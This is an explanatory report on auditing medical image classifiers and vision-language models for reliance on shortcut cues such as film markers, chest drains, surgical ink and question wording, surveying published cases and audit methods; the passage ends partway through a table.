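# Auditing medical image models and vision-language models for reliance on evidence outside the relevant region

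## What it means for a model to rely on the wrong part of an image

Medical image models take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph and return a judgement about disease, and that judgement can be right for a bad reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to score chest films for pneumonia, which was far more common at one of their hospitals than at the others. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, used the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the film, so a pneumonia network could in principle base its score on the marker instead of the lungs. The study did not establish whether the pneumonia network did so. An audit for reliance on outside evidence is meant to answer that kind of question before patients depend on the model.

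The *relevant region* is the part of an image that clinicians agree contains the evidence for a finding. For pneumonia, this is the lungs. An *outside cue* is anything else that can change the model's answer, such as a marker, a pacemaker, the border of the image or the look a particular scanner gives its images.

### From pixels to an answer

To a computer, a chest film is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Zech and colleagues shrank every film to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers. An image classifier passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic to produce a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of disease. The arithmetic depends on adjustable weights, and their network has nearly seven million. In training, the program feeds the network a labelled film, compares the output with the label, shifts the weights a little in the direction that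 would have reduced the error, and repeats this over many thousands of films. The label records whether the patient had pneumonia but not where on the film the evidence lies, so the network can learn to use any pattern that lowers the error, whether it is in the lung or in a corner of the film.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pretrained language model paired with an image encoder. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with the question to generate an answer piece by piece. The language model was trained on text first, so it has already learned a good deal about which findings occur together and which answers tend to follow which questions. An answer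 can draw on the image, the question and this background in any mixture, and the wording looks the same whatever the mixture. A *vision-language agent* is a VLM that works in several steps, for example by zooming in, calling other software or reading the patient's record before it answers. Each step adds material that the answer might rely on.

### What the usual scores measure

A threshold turns a classifier's numerical output into a yes or a no. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags at that threshold, and *specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold tends to raise sensitivity and reduce specificity. Choosing the threshold is a medical decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ovarian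 tumours, where surgeons often use a threshold of 10%. This means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for every one on a patient who has cancer.

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Suppose three diseased films score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy films score 0.5 and 0.2. The diseased film scores higher in five of the six possible diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. They also note that no AUC value by itself makes a model useful.

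A VLM that answers "yes" or "no" often gives no number by which to rank cases, so evaluators count correct answers. Plain accuracy depends on the mix of positive and negative cases. One model that Lotfinia and colleagues tested answered yes to every question, yet scored 59.7% on questions about whether a finding was present, because most of those cases had the finding. *Balanced accuracy*, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, removes this advantage. A model that always answers yes has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

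None of these measures can show what evidence a model's answer was based on. If the test films come from the same hospitals as the training films, a model that relies on the corner marker can score about as well as one that relies on the lungs, because the marker and the disease occur together in both sets. A larger test set makes the score more precise but doesn't fix this problem. Balanced accuracy exposes a model that always gives the same answer, but it can miss a model that follows the marker, because that model's answers vary and mostly match the disease. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled films of two hospital systems by ranking films only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital they came from, without using the images.

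The same logical limit applies to VLMs. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can answer correctly without finding the lesion, by relying on the question, which names the finding, or on what is typical for that part of the body. Unless someone varies the image, a correct answer is not evidence that the model used it.

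### Four questions in one complaint

The complaint that a model "looks in the wrong place" runs together four questions:

1. Is information about the disease *present* outside the relevant region?
2. Does the model *use* it?
3. Is that use *illegitimate*?
4. Will it make the model *fail* in practice?

The presence of predictive information outside the relevant region is the easiest thing to establish, but it proves the least about what a model relies on. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest films with the lungs blanked out and still detected all five conditions they tried at better than chance. The rest of the film therefore carries information about those conditions, but this doesn't show whether a model trained on whole films uses it.

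Recovering information from a model's internal features likewise doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) recovered patients' sex from these features with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex from the features lowered the AUC for chest findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover (AUC 0.774), yet removing it lowered the AUC for chest findings by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute they studied. Their method removes only information that a linear formula can recover, so the small drop for sex rules out linear use but not nonlinear use.

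Evidence outside a lung mask can be legitimate. An enlarged heart lies largely outside the lungs, and a pleural effusion, which is fluid in the space around the lung, can fall outside a lung outline drawn by software. A model that detects either condition with the lungs blanked out may be doing what a radiologist would do. If so, the auditor has drawn the wrong region for the finding. Although a pacemaker often accompanies an enlarged heart, it is not legitimate evidence of one, because it does not show the heart's size.

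*Legitimate context* is information outside the relevant region that a clinician would also rightly use, which can include the patient's sex. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) observe in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that breast cancer is more common in women, and that a model which ignores such facts may perform worse. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease and can fail elsewhere. Shortcuts are also called spurious correlations, confounders or "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's posture.

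No measurement on a model can determine which parts of an image are right or wrong for it to rely on. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". That judgment depends on what the model is for. For example, doctors insert a tube called a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around the lung). A drain is excellent evidence that someone has already diagnosed a pneumothorax, but it is useless to a model meant to catch new cases in an emergency department, because those patients do not have a drain yet.

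The drain example also shows that a model can rely on an illegitimate cue without its test scores falling. Doctors treat pneumothorax with drains at hospitals everywhere, so a model that detects drains could keep its AUC at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that cues reflecting common medical practice may generalise well and still leave the model with little clinical use. A model can also fail without a shortcut being the cause. Brown and colleagues studied a skin model that was less sensitive to acne in older patients and whose internal features strongly encoded age, which suggested an age shortcut. When they trained versions that encoded age more or less strongly, the gap between age groups did not change systematically, so they had to look for its cause elsewhere.

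### When a cue is decisive

An auditor can measure a cue's presence and correlation from existing data, but needs an intervention to test whether the model uses it. A cue is *decisive* when changing it alone changes the model's answer. Let f be the model's answer, *r* the relevant region, *c* the cue, *c*′ the altered cue and *s* everything else the model receives. The cue is decisive for this image if f(*r*, *c*, *s*) differs from f(*r*, *c*′, *s*). In work on causation, this is a but-for cause, because the answer would have been different but for the cue.

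The definition applies to one image and one alteration, so an audit has to report how often the cue is decisive across a set of images and what replaced it. Replacing the cue with a black square, a patch of plausible background or another hospital's marker can give different results. A cue is also decisive only if altering it changes the model's answer. If removing the marker lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the marker has an effect but is not decisive, because the answer stays the same.

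Holding all else fixed is hard because an edit leaves traces, and a model may react to those. Gurram and colleagues therefore pair each erased lesion with a *control edit*, the same kind of change made where it should not matter. If the answer changes after the erasure but stays the same after the control edit, the editing itself is unlikely to be the cause.

A model may answer yes on a film that contains both the finding and a cue outside the relevant region. The auditor removes the region and leaves the cue, then restores the region and removes the cue. The model can answer yes or no on each edited film, so there are four possible outcomes.

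| | Cue removed: answer stays yes | Cue removed: answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Region removed: answer stays yes** | Neither is necessary. Either one suffices, or the answer rests on something else | The cue is necessary and the region is not |
| **Region removed: answer changes** | The region is necessary and the cue is not | Both are necessary |

The differences between the cells matter because they determine which patients are harmed. Suppose the finding is a pneumothorax, the cue is a drain, and the model follows the same pattern on every film. If the model needs only the drain, it misses every untreated pneumothorax and raises a false alarm when the lung has healed but the drain is still in place. If it needs both the pneumothorax and the drain, it misses the untreated patients but correctly clears the healed ones. If either is enough, it catches the untreated patients but raises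 a false alarm for the healed ones.

That last pattern can mislead an auditor. If the auditor erases the drain, the answer stays yes because the pneumothorax is still visible, so the drain seems not to matter. If the auditor erases the signs of the pneumothorax instead, the answer stays yes because of the drain. The model uses both cues, but either one is enough for a yes. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, illustrate the same structure with arsonists who drop matches in a forest. When either of two matches would have burnt the forest down, the outcome changes only if both are taken away. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show it in a small network whose output stops rising once either of two inputs is on. When both are on, switching off just one has no effect, so a test that switches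 off one input at a time understates the importance of both.

The auditor can resolve this ambiguity by running the model again with both the region and the cue removed. If the answer changes to no, either one alone was enough to produce a yes. If the answer is still yes, it depends on something the auditor has not changed, perhaps another cue or a bias toward answering yes.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a photograph that a standard classifier labelled "racket" when shown only parts of the racket, and also when shown only part of the player's shorts. Its confidence was slightly higher for the shorts. A heat map of influential pixels may not reveal both regions. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) reports that, in a test with two patches that were each sufficient for the same output, one method tended to credit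 only one of them.

Removing part of an image tests whether that part is necessary for the model's answer. Keeping only that part and masking the rest tests whether it is sufficient. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, formally define both properties and warn against inferring one result from another. Even when a few pixels are enough for an image classifier to give an answer, adding more pixels from the same picture can change that answer. In one of their examples, a small patch was classified as a ladybug, the patch plus a handful of extra pixels from the same photograph as a newt, and the whole photograph as a ladybug again. To know the result for any cell of the table, an auditor therefore has to run that test.

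### The wording of the question

For a VLM, the wording of the question is also an outside cue, and it can determine the model's answer. The simplest check is a *text-only control*, a model that receives the question without the image. Its score shows how well a model can do from the wording alone. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, such a control scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that received the image.

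A model can use a question's wording to score well when the test set asks about a finding mostly on films that show it. If evaluators ask the identically worded question about equal numbers of films with and without the finding, the wording no longer helps and a text-only control falls to chance. This corrects the score but does not change the model, which may still answer from the question. The question and the lesion can also form an either-suffices pair, so when the auditor erases the lesion, the model still reports it because the question named it.

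Some of the text in a prompt is legitimate evidence. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from the X-ray together with the patient's symptoms, so "three days of fever and cough" is useful context, and a model that ignored it would be worse. But the question "is there a pneumonia?" is not evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia.

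## Documented cases and how each was found

Most of the documented cases date from 2018 to 2024 and concern image classifiers, not VLMs. Researchers found them by methods ranging from reviewing a network's errors to marking patients' skin with ink, and the method used to find a cue limits what they could conclude about it.

### COVID-19 on chest films

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way and used several methods to find out what the networks relied on.

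The earlier groups had pooled films from separate collections, one with only COVID-19 patients and another with none, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt this arrangement as Dataset I, which combined 112,120 negative radiographs from one American hospital with positive films from a collection of 408 images gathered from journal figures and websites. They intended Dataset II as a cleaner case. Its films all came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negatives from a single hospital and 1,596 positives from several.

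Each network was almost perfect on new X-rays from its own dataset and much worse on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for the network trained on Dataset I, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the one trained on Dataset II. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60%.

The network's complexity did not explain the drop, because simpler networks had at least as large a gap. Another possible cause was that journal figures show unusually clear cases, which would make "positive" mean different things in the two datasets. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Valencia films, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The AUC still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

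To find the cues responsible, they drew *saliency maps*, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. Their version gradually blends a reference film without COVID-19 into the film under study and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the laterality markers (the letters that show left and right), arrows printed on the journal figures, the diaphragm or the edges of the image. On one positive film, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners. Maps like these can suggest which cues a model relies on, but can't confirm it.

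They also trained a pair of generative networks. One learned to redraw negative films so that a separate network could not tell them from positive ones, and the other learned the reverse. To discourage needless changes, a penalty required a film sent through both to come back close to the original. The redrawn films had denser or clearer lungs, as real disease would suggest, but they also frequently gained or lost markers and had brighter or darker borders. On the redrawn films, the classifiers' AUC against the original labels was 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other. Their scores mostly followed the new appearance, so the edits included what the classifiers used. Because the lungs and the markers changed together, this test could not show which of them mattered.

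DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one positive and one negative film and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for an estimated probability p. The positive film's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, and the negative film's rose from −13.86 to −0.01. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's log odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's more.

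The predicted probability rose from about one in a million to just under 50% on the negative film and fell from over 99.99% to about 98.8% on the positive film. At a threshold of 50%, neither answer changes, so the marker is not decisive on either film despite its large effect. At a threshold of 10%, it is decisive on the negative film. An auditor who reports only changed answers could miss a cue this strong.

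They ran a similar test on posture. Copying the shoulders of a negative film to its top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in positive films, raised the log odds from −11.24 to −4.77, which is still a probability below 1%. The rise was similar in a second film. These experiments show that the cues can change the score, but they used too few films to show how often this happens.

Shortcuts may also account for part of the external AUC of 0.76. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and that the difference in positioning between positive and negative films carried over from one dataset to the other. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They did not measure each cue's share, but the patient characteristics they report make two of the three cues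 unlikely to explain much. The proportion of men was about eight percentage points higher among positive films in both datasets, but predicting from sex alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54. Films with the beam entering from the front were more common among positives than negatives in Valencia (58% against 5%) but less common among positives in Dataset I (26% against 40%), so a network that relied on beam direction would do worse after moving between them. Positioning is therefore more likely than the other two cues to have raised the external AUC.

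These networks were replicas of published systems. According to Allen School (2021), a news report from the researchers' department at the University of Washington, one of those systems, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". DeGrave and colleagues designed Dataset I to resemble COVID-Net's training data, so their result is good reason to distrust COVID-Net but not a direct test of it.

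Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* after trying to remove the obvious cues. They collected films in as raw a form as they could and cropped each one to a box around the lungs. The network's AUC was still 1.00 on the hospitals in the training data and 0.38 on others. A value below 0.5 means the network tended to rank patients the wrong way round, which would happen if a cue associated with COVID-19 in training was associated with ordinary pneumonia elsewhere. They treated the perfect score itself as a warning, because lung findings alone are unlikely to separate the two diseases so cleanly. Their heat maps were inconclusive, and they never identified the cue.

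### The same patient with and without the cue

Doctors often ink a suspicious mole before cutting it out, so ink in a photograph can reveal what the doctor suspected. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink. The ink was real, so the classifier could not react to traces of digital editing.

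Specificity fell from 84.1% on the clean photographs to 45.8% on the inked ones. False alarms rose from 17 to 58, so the answer changed for at least 41 of the 107 benign moles. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, a gain of one melanoma. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because ink raised scores overall without much altering their order. The AUC therefore barely reflected a change that would have sent dozens of people for needless procedures.

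Cropping the photographs to the lesion raised specificity to 97.2% (three false positives), higher than on the clean photographs. The surrounding skin may therefore have been raising scores even without ink, although cropping can also make the lesion larger in the frame. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training photographs.

Ultrasound allows a similar comparison without staging, because sonographers freeze the picture and then add text and calipers, the small marks that show where a measurement starts and ends. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) studied a network that outlines fetal organs and the mother's cervix. In 110 recordings, they compared its outlines before and after the annotations appeared on the frozen picture. For the fetal head, the two outlines scored 89 out of 100 on a standard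 measure of overlap, against 98 for a network trained on images with the annotations erased. Nothing else in the picture had changed, so the annotations must have moved the outline.

Lin and colleagues also found a cue that came partly from the network's design. Many networks surround an image with a band of zeros before processing it, which lets them detect how close a pixel is to the border. Lesions sit near the centre in a widely used set of skin photographs, so a network trained on it learned to treat the border as healthy background. The ordinary test photographs also had centred lesions, so they could not reveal the problem. Cropping them into quarters revealed it because lesions then often touched the edge.

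### Sorting the test films

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a copy of a well-known chest X-ray network. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the test set for drains to check. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, who are in far less danger than untreated patients.

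Reviewing errors by hand depends on someone recognising the pattern, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such patterns automatically. They grouped the pneumothorax films by the network's internal features and compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of films in the group with many errors, compared with 84% in the group with few. The same procedure did not separate known subgroups in a set of bone films. The method can help a reviewer, but if it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that no problem exists.

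Treated and untreated pneumothoraces can differ in ways other than the drain, such as size, so the gap in AUC does not isolate the drain's effect. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence that the drain matters, reporting that a network's confidence in pneumothorax was consistently higher on films with drains, even among patients without a pneumothorax. The size of the pneumothorax cannot easily explain this result, though the comparison is still between different patients.

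Labels can also hide the problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the public collection behind the drain study takes its labels from radiology reports, and that some films taken after treatment are still labelled positive. If the air is gone and only the drain remains, a model that answers "pneumothorax" because of the drain is scored as correct.

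In hip fractures, the suspected cues were facts about the patient and the hospital, which no one could point to on the film. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes models trained on a set of 23,602 hip films to predict fracture, five patient traits and 14 details of hospital procedure. The models could predict all 20 from the image to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's device model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. Hospital details without any image predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

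This showed that the information was present. Badgeley and colleagues tested whether the fracture model used it by building test sets in which patients without fractures increasingly resembled patients with fractures.

| Test set for the hip fracture model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no matching | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient traits, including recent falls and pain | 0.67 |
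| Matched on patient traits and hospital details | 0.52 |

When all the variables were matched, the model performed no better than chance. Some of the information it lost was legitimate context, such as age and a recent fall. But the doctor already knows these facts, and may count them twice without realizing that the model's score includes them. An urgent order is different because it partly records another doctor's suspicion.

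Badgeley and colleagues ran the matching procedure on a second hip fracture model, built by another team, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, so the comparison is not quite even, but the result shows that matching doesn't make the test too hard for a good model. Their own model was a weak detector even before matching. It used image features from a network trained on everyday photographs, with only a simple formula fitted on top, and may have captured a scanner's style more easily than a thin fracture line.

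### A signal with no visible location

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally assume they cannot see on a film. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. The researchers could not locate the signal the networks used, so auditors cannot cover it as they would a marker or a drain.

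Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnostic labels gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. When they divided the film into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and a single square usually worked almost as well as the whole film. Networks could predict race from the lungs alone and from everything except the lungs, though less well than from the full image. Covering the areas that saliency maps had highlighted lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. Networks could still predict race from films filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable.

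For the networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained to predict race, every part of the image is dispensable because the other parts carry the same information. An audit that covers one region at a time therefore faces the either-suffices problem across the whole image. The result shows that the images contain information about race, but not that a disease model uses it.

The finding may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution. Race was harder to predict, and those predictions did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

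### What has come to light since 2025

Recent work suggests that VLMs may also rely on the text of the question. Two 2026 studies described earlier found that a model without the image can outscore models that have it, and that answers often stay the same after the lesion is erased. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* shows that in these models, as in the chest drain case, a respectable average can hide a collapse in performance on a particular finding. It repeats its main test on films where a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax by hand, which avoids the problem of labels that persist after the disease has resolved.

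Research on classifiers has turned to cues missing from hospital records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that sorting test films by those records misses failures caused by subtle differences in how the image was taken. It also argues that grouping films by a network's internal features is unlikely to catch these failures, since training pushes networks to discard such differences. The hip fracture study is a partial counterexample, because the scanner was the largest source of variation in the features even though the network that produced them had never trained on X-rays. Whether the features retain differences between scanners probably depends on the network, so an auditor should check before relying on either method.

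### Who caught the problem, and when

There are few documented cases of someone finding such a cue before a model's release, and regulators found none of the cues in the cases described here. The melanoma classifier already had European approval when the ink study was published.

MultiCOVID, a system that combines chest films with blood tests to distinguish COVID-19, heart failure, other pneumonia and healthy patients, is the closest example of developers finding the problem in their own model. Hardy-Werbin, Maiques and colleagues (*MultiCOVID*, 2023) trained early versions on whole films, on the lungs alone and on films with the lungs removed. All three reached accuracies between 67% and 74%. Heat maps also highlighted areas outside the lungs, where the team suspected that oxygen tubes and catheters were misleading the model. The team removed everything but the lungs before training the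 final version, which also removed the outline of the heart, a legitimate sign of heart failure. The results gave them grounds for suspicion but did not show that any particular tube changed the model's answer.

Company researchers have published similar findings about research models. Badgeley worked at Verily, a life sciences company. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had co-authors from Imsight Technology, a medical imaging company. Their network detected fractures on chest films with an AUC of 0.93 on their own data, but only 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside collections. Its heat maps often missed the lesions that radiologists had boxed. A second network, trained on the boxes, scored 0.67 and 0.78 on the outside collections. The two networks also differed in design, so the boxes may not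 account for all of the improvement.

These documented cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is. A company that finds a shortcut in an unreleased product can fix it and has little reason to publish, so such finds mostly go unreported. Researchers also look where they expect to find shortcuts and where the data are open. Both COVID-19 studies and both chest drain studies used images from ChestX-ray14, an American collection of chest X-rays, so these cases are not fully independent.

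In the table, "ordinary validation" means a test on new images from the same sources as the training data.

| Model | Cue | Method that exposed it | Who applied it | On sale or in use? | Did ordinary validation miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on chest films (DeGrave and colleagues) | Markers, positioning; image edges suspected | External-site test, saliency maps, generative networks, marker swaps | University researchers, on replicas | Replicas no; the similar COVID-Net was in several hospitals, purpose unclear | Yes, AUC 0.99 |
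| COVID-19 against pneumonia (Ben Ahmed and colleagues) | Not identified | External-site test | University researchers, on their own model | No, research model | Yes, AUC 1.00 |
| Melanoma classifier (Winkler and colleagues) | Surgical ink | Photographs of the same lesions with and without ink | Researchers testing an existing device | Approved in Europe | Yes, on clean photographs: AUC 0.969 |
| Fetal ultrasound outlines (Lin and colleagues) | Calipers and text | Erasing them; recordings of frozen pictures | University and hospital researchers, on their own model | No, research model | Yes, test images had the same annotations |
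| Skin lesion outlines (Lin and colleagues) | Image border | Cropping so that lesions touch the edge | The same team | No, research model | Yes, test lesions were also centred |
| Pneumothorax on chest films (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | Chest drain | Radiologist's review of errors, then AUC by subgroup | University researchers, on another team's model | No, research model | Yes, AUC 0.87 |
| Hip fracture (Badgeley and colleagues) | Patient traits and hospital details | Matched test sets | Company and university researchers, on their own model | No, research model | Yes, AUC 0.78 |
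| Fracture on chest films (Luo and colleagues) | Not identified | External-site test; heat maps against radiologists' boxes | University, hospital and company researchers, on their own model | No, research model | Yes, AUC 0.93 |
| Race from medical images (Gichoya and colleagues) | No location found | Training networks to predict race, then masking and filtering | University researchers | No, built for the study | Not applicable: no diagnostic model tested |
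| MultiCOVID (Hardy-Werbin and colleagues) | Tubes and catheters suspected | Training with and without the lungs; heat maps | Its developers | No, still in development | Not applicable: caught before the final version |

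## Drawing the region and listing the suspects

Before anyone runs the model, clinicians should mark the relevant region for each finding, say what other information they would accept as legitimate context, and list the irrelevant cues they suspect the model might use. An auditor who already knows that a model reacts to the collarbones may be tempted to extend the region to include them. Among thousands of possible cues, a few will also seem to affect the model by chance, so the suspects should be chosen in advance.

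### How tightly to draw

The region depends on the finding as well as the organ. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied networks that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, where a radiologist marked the finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones on 325 images. Some findings need a new outline on every image. For example, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that pleural effusion has no fixed location. At least two clinicians should draw the region independently, to check that they agree.

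If the outline is too tight, the audit wrongly flags models that use legitimate evidence just outside it. The audit can also miss a model's reliance on a spurious cue if the outline is loose enough to include that cue. The table compares three ways of outlining the lungs on a chest X-ray.

| Outline | Cues that remain inside | Evidence it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tight mask along the edge of the lungs | Contrast, sharpness, and tubes or wires that cross the lungs | Fluid around the lung, the heart |
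| Tight mask with a margin | The same, plus devices just beside the lungs | Most of the heart |
| Box around both lungs | All of these, plus many pacemakers and parts of the shoulders | Little |

Ben Ahmed and colleagues used a box for their COVID-19 films, but the network still failed at other hospitals. A tight mask would have removed more, but not everything. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, note that contrast and sharpness vary with the X-ray machine, its software and the technician's settings. These cues affect every pixel, including those that show the disease, so no outline can exclude them.

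One practical answer is to draw two outlines. The inner one encloses what every clinician accepts as evidence, and the outer one encloses everything that at least one of them would accept. The auditor runs each test with both. If a model passes with one outline and fails with the other, the result depends on the strip between them, and the clinicians have to decide how relevant that strip is.

An outline also can't separate the region from objects that lie on top of it. A chest drain ends inside the chest, heart-monitor leads cross the lungs, and surgical ink can touch a mole. The auditor has to list these objects by name.

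### Writing the list

For a model meant to find pneumothorax in an emergency department, the region is the edge of the collapsed lung and the air beyond it. Clinicians might accept sudden breathlessness or a recent injury as context. Their suspects might include chest drains, monitor leads, corner markers, the look of an image from a portable X-ray machine, and a question that names the finding. The list should state what change would count as removing each suspect.

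Suspects can come from published cases, the technicians who take the images, and the training data. Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes software trained on over 100,000 pairs of skin images and texts to score how well an image matches a phrase. Its developers applied it to a public collection of more than 70,000 magnified skin photographs and found that lesions with an orange sticker beside them were mostly benign. They suggest that clinics often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be harmless. A dermatologist from one of those clinics would probably have been more likely to guess this than an engineer who downloaded the photographs.

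### How a saliency map works

Saliency maps are the most familiar tool for finding cues that nobody listed. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network, the same method used in training to adjust the weights, gives the gradient for every pixel. The map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

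Raw gradients look noisy, so several methods refine them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times (50 in the study by Adebayo and colleagues) and averages the gradients. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM works at a late layer, where each position corresponds to a patch of the image, and gives a coarser map. Integrated gradients works much like the maps of DeGrave and colleagues, adding up the gradients on a path from a reference image *b* to the real image *x*:

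attribution of pixel *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the reference image to 1 at the real one. The reference is often completely black, as it was in this study. A black pixel then has *xᵢ* = *bᵢ*, so its attribution is zero however much the model depends on it. Air appears dark on a chest film, so a map made with a black reference will tend to assign little attribution to the air in a pneumothorax.

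Plain gradients have a different blind spot: when either of two cues is enough for the answer, both gradients can be near zero.

With a VLM, the auditor also has to choose which words of the answer to explain. *HistoLens* (Sandeep, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) lets a pathologist select one item from a VLM's report on a tissue slide, such as the grade of staining. The software computes gradients for only that item's words and draws a heat map from the last layer of the image encoder. Sandeep and colleagues call the map "visual proof" of what the model used. On 60 slides, the reports agreed with expert annotations 86.7% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the maps are faithful to the model.

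### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps are faithful by training networks to rely on cues they had planted. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each case they attached one of three cues to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, the tag appeared on every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty group.

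They then checked that each network had learned the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, and added the cue to them. The *spurious score* is the share of these images that the network then assigns to that class. If adding the tag to 100 such hand films makes the network classify 90 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.90.

The study classed a network as "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and as "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. It left out the range in between. Its results therefore apply to networks that follow a cue nearly always or hardly ever, and partial reliance is probably harder to detect.

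Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. Two random images score far below 0.1, scores of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. The table gives the range of scores across four saliency methods on the hand films.

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
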